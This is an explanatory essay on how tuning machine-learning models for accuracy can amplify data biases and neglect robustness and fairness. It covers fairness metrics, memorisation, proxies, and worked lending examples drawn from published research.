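# How tuning machine-learning models for accuracy can amplify small data biases and neglect robustness and fairness

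## How models are tuned and how group errors are measured

In hyperparameter tuning, developers train a machine-learning model many times under different settings and keep the version that predicts best on data they held back from training. It is a routine part of building predictive systems, including the models banks use to score loan applicants. Some researchers argue that tuning for accuracy alone can produce a model that treats some groups of people worse than others, or that fails when conditions change. Whether they are right depends on what developers compare during tuning and on which errors count as unfair.

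### Parameters, hyperparameters and held-out data

A supervised learning algorithm takes examples with known answers, such as past loans and whether each borrower repaid, and produces a model that predicts the answer for new cases. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that the algorithm adjusts during training. Hyperparameters are settings that must be chosen before training starts, such as the depth of a decision tree or the strength of a penalty on large parameter values. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) describes parameters as an output of the learning algorithm and hyperparameters as an input to it. A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameter values.

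Even a simple model can have several hyperparameters. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment in which Yogatama and colleagues used logistic regression (a weighted sum of input features, converted into a probability) to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. They tuned seven hyperparameters, including the length of the word sequences to count, whether to drop very common words, and the type and strength of the penalty. After tuning, the model reached 91.56% accuracy on Amazon electronics reviews. Tuning had brought it nearly level with two convolutional neural networks, a much more complex kind of model that can fit very complicated patterns, which scored 91.58% and 92.22%.

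The penalty in that experiment is a form of regularisation, a term for any setting that limits how closely a model fits its training data. It also shows why developers cannot choose hyperparameters on the training data. During training, the algorithm minimises its average error plus the penalty. Franceschi and colleagues point out that if the algorithm could also choose the penalty's strength, it would always take the smallest value available, whatever the data, because a penalty can only add to the total. The model would then be free to fit chance patterns in its training examples (overfitting) and would predict poorly on new ones.

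Developers split their data into training, validation and test sets. The algorithm fits parameters on the training set, and the developers compare configurations on the validation set. They keep the test set aside until the end and use it only on the chosen model. They need it because the best of many noisy validation scores is partly due to luck, so it overstates how well the chosen model will do on new data. In a bad case, which researchers call overtuning, the search moves to a configuration that scores better on the validation data but does worse on new data than one it had already found. Test data can also leak into the search by accident, for example when developers fill in missing values or select features using the combined data before they split it (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022, *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*).

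When data are scarce, a single split wastes some of them and gives an unreliable estimate of the error. Cross-validation instead divides the data into *k* parts and trains the model *k* times, each time leaving out a different part and measuring the error on it. The score is the average of the *k* errors. Each configuration therefore needs *k* training runs instead of one.

Tuning itself fits in one line, here in the notation of Franceschi and colleagues:

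λ* = arg min over λ in Λ of *M*(*A*(*D*, λ), *V*)

λ is a configuration and Λ the set of configurations under consideration. *A*(*D*, λ) is the model that the learning algorithm *A* produces from the training set *D* under that configuration, and *M* is the model's error on the validation set *V*, usually an average over the examples in *V*. "Arg min" picks out the configuration at which this error is smallest, or in other words the one with the best validation score. With cross-validation, the average over the *k* rounds takes the place of the single error.

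The search compares configurations only by their value of *M*. If *M* is the share of wrong predictions, two configurations with the same share rank equally, even if their mistakes are split differently between men and women.

Developers have several ways to run the search:

- **Grid search.** The developer lists a few values for each hyperparameter, and the program trains a model under every combination. The combinations multiply quickly: five values for each of six hyperparameters already mean 15,625 training runs.
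- **Random search.** The program draws configurations at random from ranges that the developer sets, until the budget runs out. It does well when only a few hyperparameters matter: if three of them must each land in the right half of their range, 23 draws give a 95% chance of at least one success.
- **Bayesian optimisation.** The program fits a cheap statistical model to the scores it has collected so far and uses that model to pick the next configuration, balancing promising regions against unexplored ones. DeepMind tuned its Go program AlphaGo this way and raised its win rate in self-play from 50% to 66.5%.
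- **Hyperband.** The program starts many configurations on a small budget, such as a few passes over the data, then drops the weak ones and gives the survivors more. This saves a great deal of computation, provided that early scores are a fair guide to final ones.

These methods differ in how much computation they need and how good a configuration they usually find, but all of them minimise whatever *M* the developer supplies. *M* can measure things other than predictive error. Karl and colleagues survey searches that optimise several objectives at once, including fairness and robustness, and report that practitioners often neglect these searches because they don't know about them or lack convenient software.

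### What "bias" means

One contributor to *Five views on the foundations of data science* calls bias perhaps "the most useless word in data science", because it can mean anything from a harmless statistical pattern to racism. This ambiguity is a problem for any claim that small biases grow into large ones.

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is too high or too low on average. Bischl and colleagues give an example that harms no one. A developer who trains on two thirds of the data and tests on the rest slightly underestimates performance, because a model trained on all the data would do a little better.

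Data bias occurs when data misrepresent a group because of past decisions, wrong labels or too few examples. A phone app that detects potholes covers only the roads where phone owners drive. A bank learns whether an applicant would have defaulted only if it grants the loan, so its records contain no outcomes for rejected applicants. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), Shira Mitchell and colleagues distinguish such mismatches between the sample and the world as it is from societal bias. They class the mismatches as "statistical bias", using the term more broadly than usual. Societal bias exists in the world itself, so even a perfect sample would record it. Their example is crime rates, which depend partly on how a society defines crime.

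Unfair outcomes are a separate issue because they concern what happens to people when somebody acts on a model's predictions. A model trained on a representative sample can still produce unfair outcomes if the world it represents is unjust, and distorted data may not affect outcomes if the model doesn't use the distorted variable. Bias amplification means that a model shows a larger difference between groups than a stated baseline, such as the difference already present in its data. Researchers have proposed several formal measures of bias amplification, and the results depend heavily on which baseline is chosen.

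### Measuring a group gap in lending decisions

Saying that a model treats groups differently requires comparing a specific rate between them. A group gap is the difference between two groups in a stated error or approval rate. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, calculated many such rates for a single model, so their study is useful for seeing how the rates diverge. They trained an ordinary logistic regression on the German Credit Dataset, which labels 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. They compared married and divorced men with married and divorced women (the dataset contains no single women). The table gives their rates as approximate numbers per 100 applicants of each sex, counting a prediction of good credit as an approval.

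| Per 100 applicants | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Good credit | 69 | 65 |
| Good credit and approved | 59 | 56 |
| Bad credit | 31 | 35 |
| Bad credit but approved | 22 | 19 |
| All approved | 81 | 75 |

*Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates across groups, or P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where Ŷ = 1 is an approval and A marks the group. The model fails this criterion because its approval rates differ by six percentage points.

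*Equal opportunity* requires the lender to approve the same share of applicants with good credit (Y = 1) in each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1). This share, called the true positive rate, is 86% for both sexes, so the model passes.

*Equal false positive rates* applies the same condition to applicants with bad credit (Y = 0). Verma and Rubin found rates of 70% for men and 55% for women, a gap of 15 percentage points.

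*Equalised odds* requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates together. The model fails on the second count.

The model seems fair to women if judged by equal opportunity alone, but not if judged only by false positive rates. The effect of a false positive also depends on the application. In lending, it benefits the applicant by granting a loan their credit did not warrant, and men with bad credit get this benefit more often than women with bad credit. In criminal justice, where "positive" usually means a prediction of reoffending, a false positive can deprive someone of their freedom.

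Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was flawed. Demographic parity allows a lender to choose carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. If the groups repay at different rates, it also rules out even a perfect predictor. The table shows this second problem on a small scale. If the lender cut the false positive rate for men to 55%, equalised odds would hold, but the lender would still approve about 76% of men and 75% of women, because a larger share of the men in the data have good credit.

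The usual validation score shows none of these gaps. The model makes about 68 correct decisions per 100 men and 72 per 100 women, so it is slightly more accurate for women, even though its approvals favour men. A developer who tuned for accuracy would see only the overall figure of around 70%.

### Robustness

Robustness is how well performance holds when the data or conditions differ from those of development. The tuning formula doesn't measure this either, because developers normally take *V* from the same source as *D*, so the validation score estimates how the model will do if nothing changes. In a 2017 study, Shankar and colleagues found that image models trained on pictures from a narrow range of places did much worse on pictures from elsewhere. A validation set from the original places would not have revealed the problem. In lending, the data more often differ by time than by place,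 for example when the economy turns or a new kind of customer starts to apply.

### The claim that tuning amplifies bias

In May 2021 six members of the model-risk group at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, joined these topics into one argument. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Fairness, and Accountability with AI and ML Algorithms*, were writing a general overview for bankers, and the argument takes up only a few lines of it. It has four steps:

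1. Flexible learners fit whatever is in the data. They can "learn every bit of information in the data", in the bank's phrase, and may even come to recognise individual records.
2. Tuning rewards only prediction. Developers aim the search at predictive performance and in doing so ignore robustness and fairness.
3. Small biases in the data therefore come out larger in the model.
4. Protected groups, the people whom law shields from discrimination by a trait such as race, sex or age, are harmed. The danger is greatest where the training data contain few of them, since predictions for them can then be inaccurate or unstable.

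Validation data and regularisation are meant to stop a model from overfitting, but Zhou and colleagues argue that they don't fully solve the problem, especially if the validation set contains the same biases as the training set. This seems largely right. Held-out data expose a pattern that arose by chance in the training sample, because it doesn't recur. But if a bank's past staff consistently marked down one group's applications, that pattern recurs in every split, and a model scores better by learning it.

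They also say bank developers worsen the problem by using automated tools to derive hundreds more predictors from the thousands they already have, in the hope of tiny gains in performance. Nobody reviews all of these predictors, and some will be proxies for race or sex.

The overview reports no experiment on tuning and cites a single source for both amplification and the resulting harm. *Bias, Fairness and Accountability with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), a journal version by five of the overview's six authors, appeared in the *International Statistical Review*. The overview attributes amplification to a search that succeeds at a narrow goal, but it attributes the harm to "poor optimization", which sounds like a search done badly and would need a different remedy.

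### Hooker's essay

The only source is *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021), an essay by Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain. Hooker argues against the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset and adds no harm of its own.

Hooker argues that fixing everything in the data would require developers to know in advance which sensitive features cause the problem, and to have complete labels for those features and every proxy. They can do neither for most real datasets, especially images and text. Some data bias will therefore always remain, and how much harm it does will depend on the model developers build with that data. Hooker adds that everyone in the field already accepts that architecture, training objective and hyperparameters affect a model's accuracy, so it would be odd if they had no effect on its other properties.

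Most datasets have a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones. Members of protected groups are often in the tail, so a design choice that shifts errors towards rare examples shifts them towards those people. Hooker cites experiments in which this happened. Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2019) trained models with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one record, and accuracy fell disproportionately for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. Hooker and colleagues found that compressing a neural network preserved performance on common features but reduced it on rare ones, some of them related to gender and age. Jiang and colleagues (2020) found that networks learn difficult and rare examples late in training, so the decision about when to stop affects those examples most.

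This is good evidence that design choices affect groups, but it supports the bank's argument less than the citation suggests. Developers add privacy noise and compress models for reasons other than accuracy, and usually lose some accuracy by doing so. Clipping, pruning and early stopping also limit what a model can learn, and the models did worse on rare examples when limited this way. The bank was worried about the opposite case, models flexible enough to absorb everything in their data. Both could be true, since a model might need flexibility to serve a small group well and also use it to learn prejudice against that group, but evidence for one does not prove the other.

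Hooker's general case for trade-offs rests on an analogy between training a model and building a house from a fixed stock of bricks, where a larger living room means smaller rooms elsewhere. On this view, developers who put accuracy first must give up something else. Hardt and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this always holds for fairness. A perfect predictor automatically satisfies equalised odds, and they argue that the criterion gets easier to meet as predictions improve. Their point depends on trustworthy labels, however, because predicting the recorded outcomes more accurately does not help if those outcomes are the product of prejudice.

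Stinson (2025), a philosopher at Queen's University in Canada, also argues that algorithms themselves can be biased. Stinson's examples include recommender systems, academic search engines and the algorithm that moderated British A-level grades in 2020. This matters to Stinson because the designers of a biased algorithm then cannot put all the blame on whoever collected the data. Hooker similarly criticizes developers who treat bias as somebody else's problem.

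### Where the argument can break

Each of the four steps can hold or fail independently of the others. Flexible learners can fit nearly anything, but whether a particular one does so after tuning depends on how much regularisation the search selects. Tuning rewards only prediction by construction when *M* contains nothing else, but this changes once a developer adds a fairness measure. A search that does not account for the group gap could widen it, narrow it or leave it unchanged, and developers can only find out which by measuring it.

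Amplification is measured against a baseline, such as the approval rates in the training data. A model that approves men and women at exactly those rates has amplified nothing by that standard, however unjust the rates are. It can still harm protected groups by carrying past discrimination into new decisions. A model that does amplify a gap may not cause harm the law recognises, because the legal tests depend on more than the gap's size.

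## Choosing the learner: what flexible models take from their data

Developers have to choose a learner before they can tune it. The first step of the Wells Fargo argument is that flexible learners fit whatever is in the data, including mistakes. How a model handles a mistake depends on how it fits its data, and a very small dataset is enough to show the differences.

### Four learners and one wrong label

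Suppose a lender has records of eight past borrowers, whose debts were 10%, 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of their income. The four at 40% or below repaid and the other four defaulted, but a clerk mistakenly recorded the 20% borrower as a default. A good model would still approve anyone below about 45%.

Logistic regression fits one smooth curve. With a single input it has two parameters, which set the curve's position and steepness, so the curve can't dip at 20% and recover at 30%. Trained on these records, it gives the 20% borrower a 75% chance of repaying, so it predicts repayment despite the clerk's error. But the error still lowers the point at which the chance falls below one half from 45% to 34%, so the model now rejects the 40% borrower, who repaid.

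A decision tree divides the borrowers with yes-or-no questions. At each step the algorithm tries every possible cut and keeps the one that leaves the two sides least mixed. The first cut falls at 45%. Everyone above it defaulted, and according to the records, three of the four below it repaid. A tree that stopped there would be right about all eight people. If nothing stops it, the algorithm continues until each leaf (a final group) contains only one outcome. It cuts the lower four at 25%, then separates the 10% borrower from the 20% borrower at 15%. The finished tree matches every record, but it refuses anyone with debts between 15% and 25% of income while approving people on either side.

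Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. In the simplest version, repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, and the model starts from the average, 0.375. The first one-cut tree splits at 45% and moves the prediction to 0.75 for the lower four borrowers and 0 for the upper four. The largest remaining error is for the mislabelled borrower, so the next two trees cut at 25% and 15%, on either side of that borrower, whose prediction falls to 0.43. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model matches all eight records, including the wrong one. Practical versions take smaller steps and use hundreds of trees, but they also fit each tree to the remaining errors.

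| Debt as share of income | Record | Logistic regression | Full tree | Boosting, three trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | repaid | 0.87 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 20% | default (wrong) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 30% | repaid | 0.58 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 40% | repaid | 0.38 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 50% to 80% | default | 0.22 to 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, and training repeatedly adjusts all its parameters slightly to reduce the error. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can match any labels on *n* distinct examples with *d* input variables. Their construction places the examples along a line and gives each one its own unit, which becomes active just before that example and bends the output up or down to match the label. For the eight borrowers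 this takes 17 weights, and real networks often have far more parameters than training examples.

Ordinary training produces the same result in a different way. Early in training, examples that share a pattern all move the parameters in the same direction, while the effects of wrong labels largely cancel out, according to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024). Once the network fits the common cases, their errors are close to zero and only the unusual examples still change the parameters, so it fits the wrong labels last.

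With the flexible models, the clerk's mistake harms only people who resemble the mislabelled borrower, whereas with logistic regression part of the harm falls on someone else. If most people with debts near 20% belong to one protected group, the tree and the boosted model concentrate the harm on that group. Regularisation can prevent this. Requiring every leaf to hold at least three borrowers would stop the tree after its first cut, which is the right result here, but it would also make the tree ignore a lone record that was accurate.

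### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training finds such solutions. They gave a random class to each of the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR10, a ten-class dataset, and trained standard networks without changing the hyperparameters. An Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters, trained without explicit regularisation, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, about as good as guessing. When trained on the true labels, again without explicit regularisation, it reached 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set.

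The result held at a larger scale. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception network matched 95.20% of the random labels. It still matched 91.18% with two common kinds of regularisation, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (which disables random units during training). However, weight decay did prevent a smaller network, AlexNet, from fitting random labels on CIFAR10.

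So the bank's concern that a model may recognise individual records is realistic, and a perfect training score does not show whether the labels mean anything. But the experiment measured what networks can fit when there is no pattern to find. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues compared that case with real data in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). They trained a network for a single pass over the data, from 100 different random starts. On real images, many examples came out right every time or wrong every time, which suggests that the network learned patterns that some examples fit better than others. When they replaced the images with random noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. They also found that well-tuned dropout made networks worse at fitting noise without reducing their accuracy on real data.

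When they mixed noise images into a set of handwritten digits, the best validation accuracy required a larger network, contrary to the idea that a noisy dataset calls for a simpler model. They suggest that a larger network can fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real digits, much as the tree kept the clerk's mistake from affecting the 40% borrower. But with random labels on CIFAR10, they saw no relationship between network size and validation accuracy.

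*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a model can fit its training data perfectly, including the errors, and yet predict well. The puzzle extends beyond neural networks. Random forests, which average many trees, and AdaBoost, an early form of boosting, also reach their best accuracy on many problems while fitting the training data perfectly.

### Why rare cases have to be memorised

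Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offered an explanation that bears directly on small groups. It begins with a definition. The memorisation of example *i*, which has label *y*ᵢ, is

mem(*i*) = P(a model trained with *i* predicts *y*ᵢ) − P(a model trained without *i* predicts *y*ᵢ)

The full tree predicts a default for the mislabelled borrower when trained with that record and a repayment when trained without it, so the value is 1, meaning the tree memorised the record completely. Logistic regression predicts repayment either way, so its value is 0.

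Feldman models a population as a mixture of many subpopulations, a few of them common and most of them rare. In a sample of *n* people, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Such a lone example may come from a subpopulation that makes up about one part in *n* of the population, in which case similar people will turn up again and its label is useful. It may also be a freak that will never recur. A single example can't show which it is. Rare subpopulations together make up a large share of a long-tailed population, so an algorithm that skips the lone examples gives up a lot of accuracy, and the best policy is to memorise them all. In Feldman's notation,

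expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of lone examples the model gets wrong)

where τ₁ depends on how common the rare subpopulations are. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. With ten classes, an algorithm that fails to fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points above the optimum, which is itself about 15%.

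A protected group contains many subpopulations, and the smaller the group's share of the data, the more of them appear only once or never. Feldman compares two groups with 5,000 subpopulations each, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. Limiting memorisation to one half adds 1.5 percentage points to the larger group's error and 3.5 to the smaller group's. This accounts for the results Hooker cited, in which privacy noise and compression harmed rare cases most.

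Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They estimated memorisation by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and comparing, for every example, the networks trained on it with those trained without it. Computing memorisation directly would have taken millions of runs, because it requires retraining without each example in turn. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

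Their more telling result comes from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised a network's chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. Removing the training images in those pairs lowered overall test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Some of this is an artefact, because the strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and most of those showed similar-looking objects in different photographs.

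The same mechanism embeds label errors in the model. If a wrong label belongs to a common kind of case, the many correct labels around it reveal the right answer, so a model need not memorise the wrong one, but a lone case has no such neighbours. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, notes that during training a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a useful example of a rare subpopulation. Suppose a bank has had only one customer who was paid by the day, and a clerical error recorded that customer as a defaulter. A model flexible enough to learn from that customer will probably refuse the next one like them.

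Feldman's argument assumes that a recorded label is more likely to be right than any alternative. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* warns that memorisation may reduce performance when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to ordinary datasets. In lending records shaped by prejudice, the assumption can fail for one group even if it holds for everyone else.

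### When memorising a small group does not help it

A model can fit a group's training examples and still predict poorly for the group's other members. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests a network on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The network scored about 97% on both common combinations, in training and in testing. Its score fell from 48% on training images to 36% on test images for landbirds on water, and from 70% to 57% for waterbirds on land.

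They then looked for where the network stored the unusual cases. Setting two or three of its units to zero changed training accuracy by up to 12 points for the uncommon combinations, but by barely 2 points for the common ones. You and colleagues conclude that a few units memorise the minority images, and that this makes predictions for those groups fragile. *FairDropout* (2025) reports similar signs of memorisation among minority groups in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. But a network that gets only 48% of a group's training images right has mostly failed to fit that group, so memorisation can explain only part of the group's poor result.

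These findings are compatible with Feldman's. A memorised example helps when the model treats later cases as similar to it. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the correct label for most images, so a network can learn a rule about backgrounds and memorise a few exceptions without learning what a waterbird looks like. A lender's model could likewise memorise which members of a small group repaid and still score new applicants by the majority's pattern.

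### How a model rebuilds a removed trait

Lenders usually leave race and sex out of their models, but other variables can act as proxies by carrying some of the same information. Zhou and colleagues cite research on "digital footprints" in credit scoring. Whether an applicant uses a Mac or a PC, or has their own name in their email address, helps predict default, but it also tracks social and economic differences that are proxies for protected groups.

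Flexible learners can also identify a group from a combination of variables when no single variable is a proxy. Suppose that in the north of a city members of a minority use phone company X and everyone else uses company Y, while in the south it is the other way round. If the numbers are balanced, neither an applicant's district nor their phone company alone gives any information about their group, but the two together identify it exactly. A tree that splits on district and then on phone company isolates the minority applicants. Logistic regression can't do this unless a developer adds a variable for the combination, because it gives company X the same weight in both districts.

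A learning algorithm combines variables into a proxy for group membership only if doing so reduces the error on the training labels. This happens when group membership helps predict those labels beyond what the other variables already explain. If past staff marked the minority down, the proxy reduces the error, and the model uses group membership indirectly even without the group variable.

It is less certain how readily learners find such combinations in practice. The phone example is the smallest case of a parity function, whose answer depends on whether an even or odd number of inputs are "on". *Sometimes less is more* (2026) explains that parity with many inputs is a standard hard problem for the methods used to train networks. A model is more likely to rebuild a trait from several variables that each reveal a little of it, and logistic regression can add those up too.

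*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) reports a model whose error rates differed by sex even though sex was not an input. The model, a random forest, used US census records for 32,561 adults to predict who earned more than $50,000. It wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of the men who earned less, but for only 3.3% of the women who did. The data included marital status and other variables related to sex, which may have acted as proxies. But more men than women in the data had high incomes, which could produce a gap even if the model did not infer sex. Logistic regression gave similar results, so the gap did not depend on a flexible learner.

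### What flexible models leave out

Despite the results of the random-label experiments, networks can ignore very useful information, so the bank's phrase about "every bit of information" is not literally true. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined pairs of images into one. Every image in the first class combined a handwritten 0 with a car, and every image in the second combined a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the networks relied entirely on the digit, and their predictions stayed the same when the researchers scrambled the vehicles. Bigger networks, regularisation and ensembles did not change this. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method that gets networks to use the vehicle half as well by singling out their most important internal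 features, but standard training does not do this.

A network can easily reach zero training error while ignoring information in the images. Once the digit is enough to classify every training image correctly, no error remains to make the network learn to use the vehicle. Networks may even rely on an easy feature instead of a more predictive one. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks classifying textures relied on a few coarse components of the image, although the many fine ones predicted the label better.

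Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a rule for which features win. They treat learning as compression, in which a good model gives the shortest total description of itself and the training labels:

chosen model = arg min over *p* of [*L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*)]

*L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe model *p*, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the model's predictions are imperfect. Suppose a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per label, while a better rule takes 400 bits and needs 0.1. The shortcut requires fewer bits in total until there are 1,500 training examples, after which the better rule does. In experiments with coloured digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved between features in the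 order the theory predicts.

More data can therefore make a model more robust by making the real pattern worth learning. But Marty and colleagues also describe how, with still more data, a network may add complicated cues that predict well only in the places its data came from, and then do worse somewhere new.

Applied to lending, the rule suggests that a model may harm a small group by learning too little about it, which is a different danger from the one the bank describes. If the group's repayment follows its own pattern, only that group's records can justify the extra complexity of learning it. With few such records, the model may apply the majority's pattern to everyone. Nearly all of these experiments used images, though, and loan records are tables with far fewer inputs, so the strength of the effect in lending is uncertain.

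### When a simpler model treats a group worse

Chen and colleagues provide a way to separate these explanations. They imagine training the same learner on many different samples and split each group's average error into three parts:

error for group *a* = *N*ₐ + *B*ₐ + *V*ₐ

*N*, the noise, is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available variables. *B*, the bias in the statistical sense, comes from the difference between the learner's typical prediction and the best possible one. *V*, the variance, comes from how much its predictions change from one training sample to another. (When the error is a share of wrong decisions, the noise and variance terms carry weights that can be negative: if the typical prediction is wrong, a change may correct it.) The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

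gap = |(*N*₀ − *N*₁) + (*B*₀ − *B*₁) + (*V*₀ − *V*₁)|

A simple model is less accurate for a group when the model's bias is larger for that group. Suppose 900 salaried borrowers become steadily riskier as their debts rise, while 100 farmers are safest with moderate debts, because those farmers have invested in equipment. Logistic regression on debt and occupation predicts that repayment becomes less likely as debt rises for everyone, which is correct for the salaried majority but wrong for farmers with little debt. A decision tree can fit farmers with a separate branch, but that branch would be based on only 100 people and would change with a different sample, so higher variance may offset some of the reduction in bias.

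Imperfect measurements can have a similar effect. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that random errors in an input flatten a fitted line. The line stays closer to the larger group, so a smaller group whose average is far from the overall mean gets larger prediction errors, even though group membership is not an input to the model.

Chen and colleagues warn that regularisation can also raise bias for one group, and should be considered only when there is reason to think the original bias is already minimal. Their case studies show that the remedy depends on which part of the error differs:

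- **Income.** Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. Even with unlimited data, they estimated, a gap of about four percentage points would remain, and about eight for false positives. Men's incomes also seemed harder to predict from the census variables, which would be a difference in noise.
- **Book reviews.** Only 18% of 13,244 reviews concerned books by women, and a random forest predicted those ratings with a mean squared error of 0.358, against 0.224 for books by men. The noise was about equal. When the researchers trained a linear regression on a growing share of reviews of women's books, its error on them fell well below its error for men.
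- **Intensive care.** Using clinical notes from 25,879 patients, a logistic regression predicted who would die in hospital. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. More records seemed unlikely to help, so the researchers recommended collecting new variables, such as laboratory results.

The hospital data also show that a small group doesn't always have the highest error. Hispanic patients made up only about 3% of the sample but had the lowest error, lower than that of White patients, who made up about 71%.

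Developers usually can't measure noise or bias directly, because both depend on the best possible predictor, which nobody knows. But they can compare two learners on the same data, where the noise is the same for both and cancels out. They can estimate each learner's variance by repeated resampling. After subtracting the variance, they can see whether the simpler learner's bias differs more between the groups. A bank could run this comparison before deciding that logistic regression is the fairer choice.

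Chen and colleagues don't analyze historical prejudice in the labels, so the comparison treats the recorded outcomes as correct and can't show whether a model has learned that prejudice.

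## Setting model size, regularisation and training time

After choosing a learner, developers decide how large to make the model, how strongly to regularise it and how long to train it. These settings limit how much the model can learn about individual cases. A model that learns little about individuals has to rely on group averages, which can turn a small difference between groups into a very large one.

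### How 4 points become 100

Suppose 52% of one group and 48% of another have positive labels, and a model's only input is which group a person belongs to. The most accurate rule predicts positive for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, which turns a difference of 4 percentage points in the data into one of 100 points in the predictions.

The rule is right for 52% of each group. A rule that made positive predictions at random, at the 52% and 48% rates in the data, would keep the difference between the groups at 4 points but would be right only 50.1% of the time. A search for accuracy therefore selects the first rule, with the whole increase in the difference, for a gain of less than two points of accuracy.

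The model's probabilities of 52% and 48% are correct, and the jump comes from turning them into yes-or-no decisions at a 50% cut-off. A lender that used the same probabilities to set interest rates would offer the two groups almost the same rates.

Better information about individuals can remove the effect. Suppose everyone also takes a test that matches their true label 80% of the time, in both groups. The most accurate rule then follows the test and ignores the group, because the test is stronger evidence than odds of 52 to 48. It predicts positive for 51.2% of the first group and 48.8% of the second, so the difference shrinks to 2.4 points. Group membership would change the decisions only if the test were right less than 52% of the time. Real evidence varies in strength, so some applicants will be close enough to the cut-off for their group to change the decision, but good evidence reduces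 their number.

A model can therefore be accurate without amplifying bias. Whether it amplifies bias depends on whether it can extract the evidence about individuals, which depends partly on its hyperparameters.

### Two measures of amplification

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, proposed a measure that compares the rate of positive predictions in each group with the rate of positive labels. For a single yes-or-no label it is

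amplification = average over groups *a* of *s*ₐ × [P(Ŷ = 1 | A = *a*) − P(Y = 1 | A = *a*)]

where *s*ₐ is +1 if the group's share of positive labels is above the overall share and −1 if it is below. In the example without the test, the first group contributes 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. The second contributes −(0 − 0.48), which is also 0.48, so the average is 0.48. With the test, the value is −0.008. Zero means that the predictions reproduce the label rates, and a negative value means that they narrow the difference.

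The measure is "directional" because it separates the effect of a person's group on the predicted label from the effect of the label on the predicted group. An earlier measure, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2017, combined the two. In one collection of everyday photographs, 70% of the people shown with keyboards were men, and in a model's output the figure was 83%. Wang and Russakovsky found that the error came from labelling too many of the people beside keyboards as male. The model predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men, although the combined measure could be read as showing that it predicted too many.

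They also found that the cut-off could matter more than the training. When they moved the cut-off so that the model labelled the right proportion of people as men, the older measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

Both versions treat the labels as correct. Wang and Russakovsky applied the directional measure to COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and found almost no amplification at nearly all cut-offs. Yet false positive rates differed widely between the two racial groups they compared at every realistic cut-off. They conclude that a risk score that doesn't amplify bias is not necessarily fair, especially when the labels come from arrest records that may be biased.

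Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, compare errors instead of prediction rates. They train one shared model on everybody and a separate model on each group, then calculate

ratio = |*R*₂(shared) − *R*₁(shared)| ÷ |*R*₂(separate) − *R*₁(separate)|

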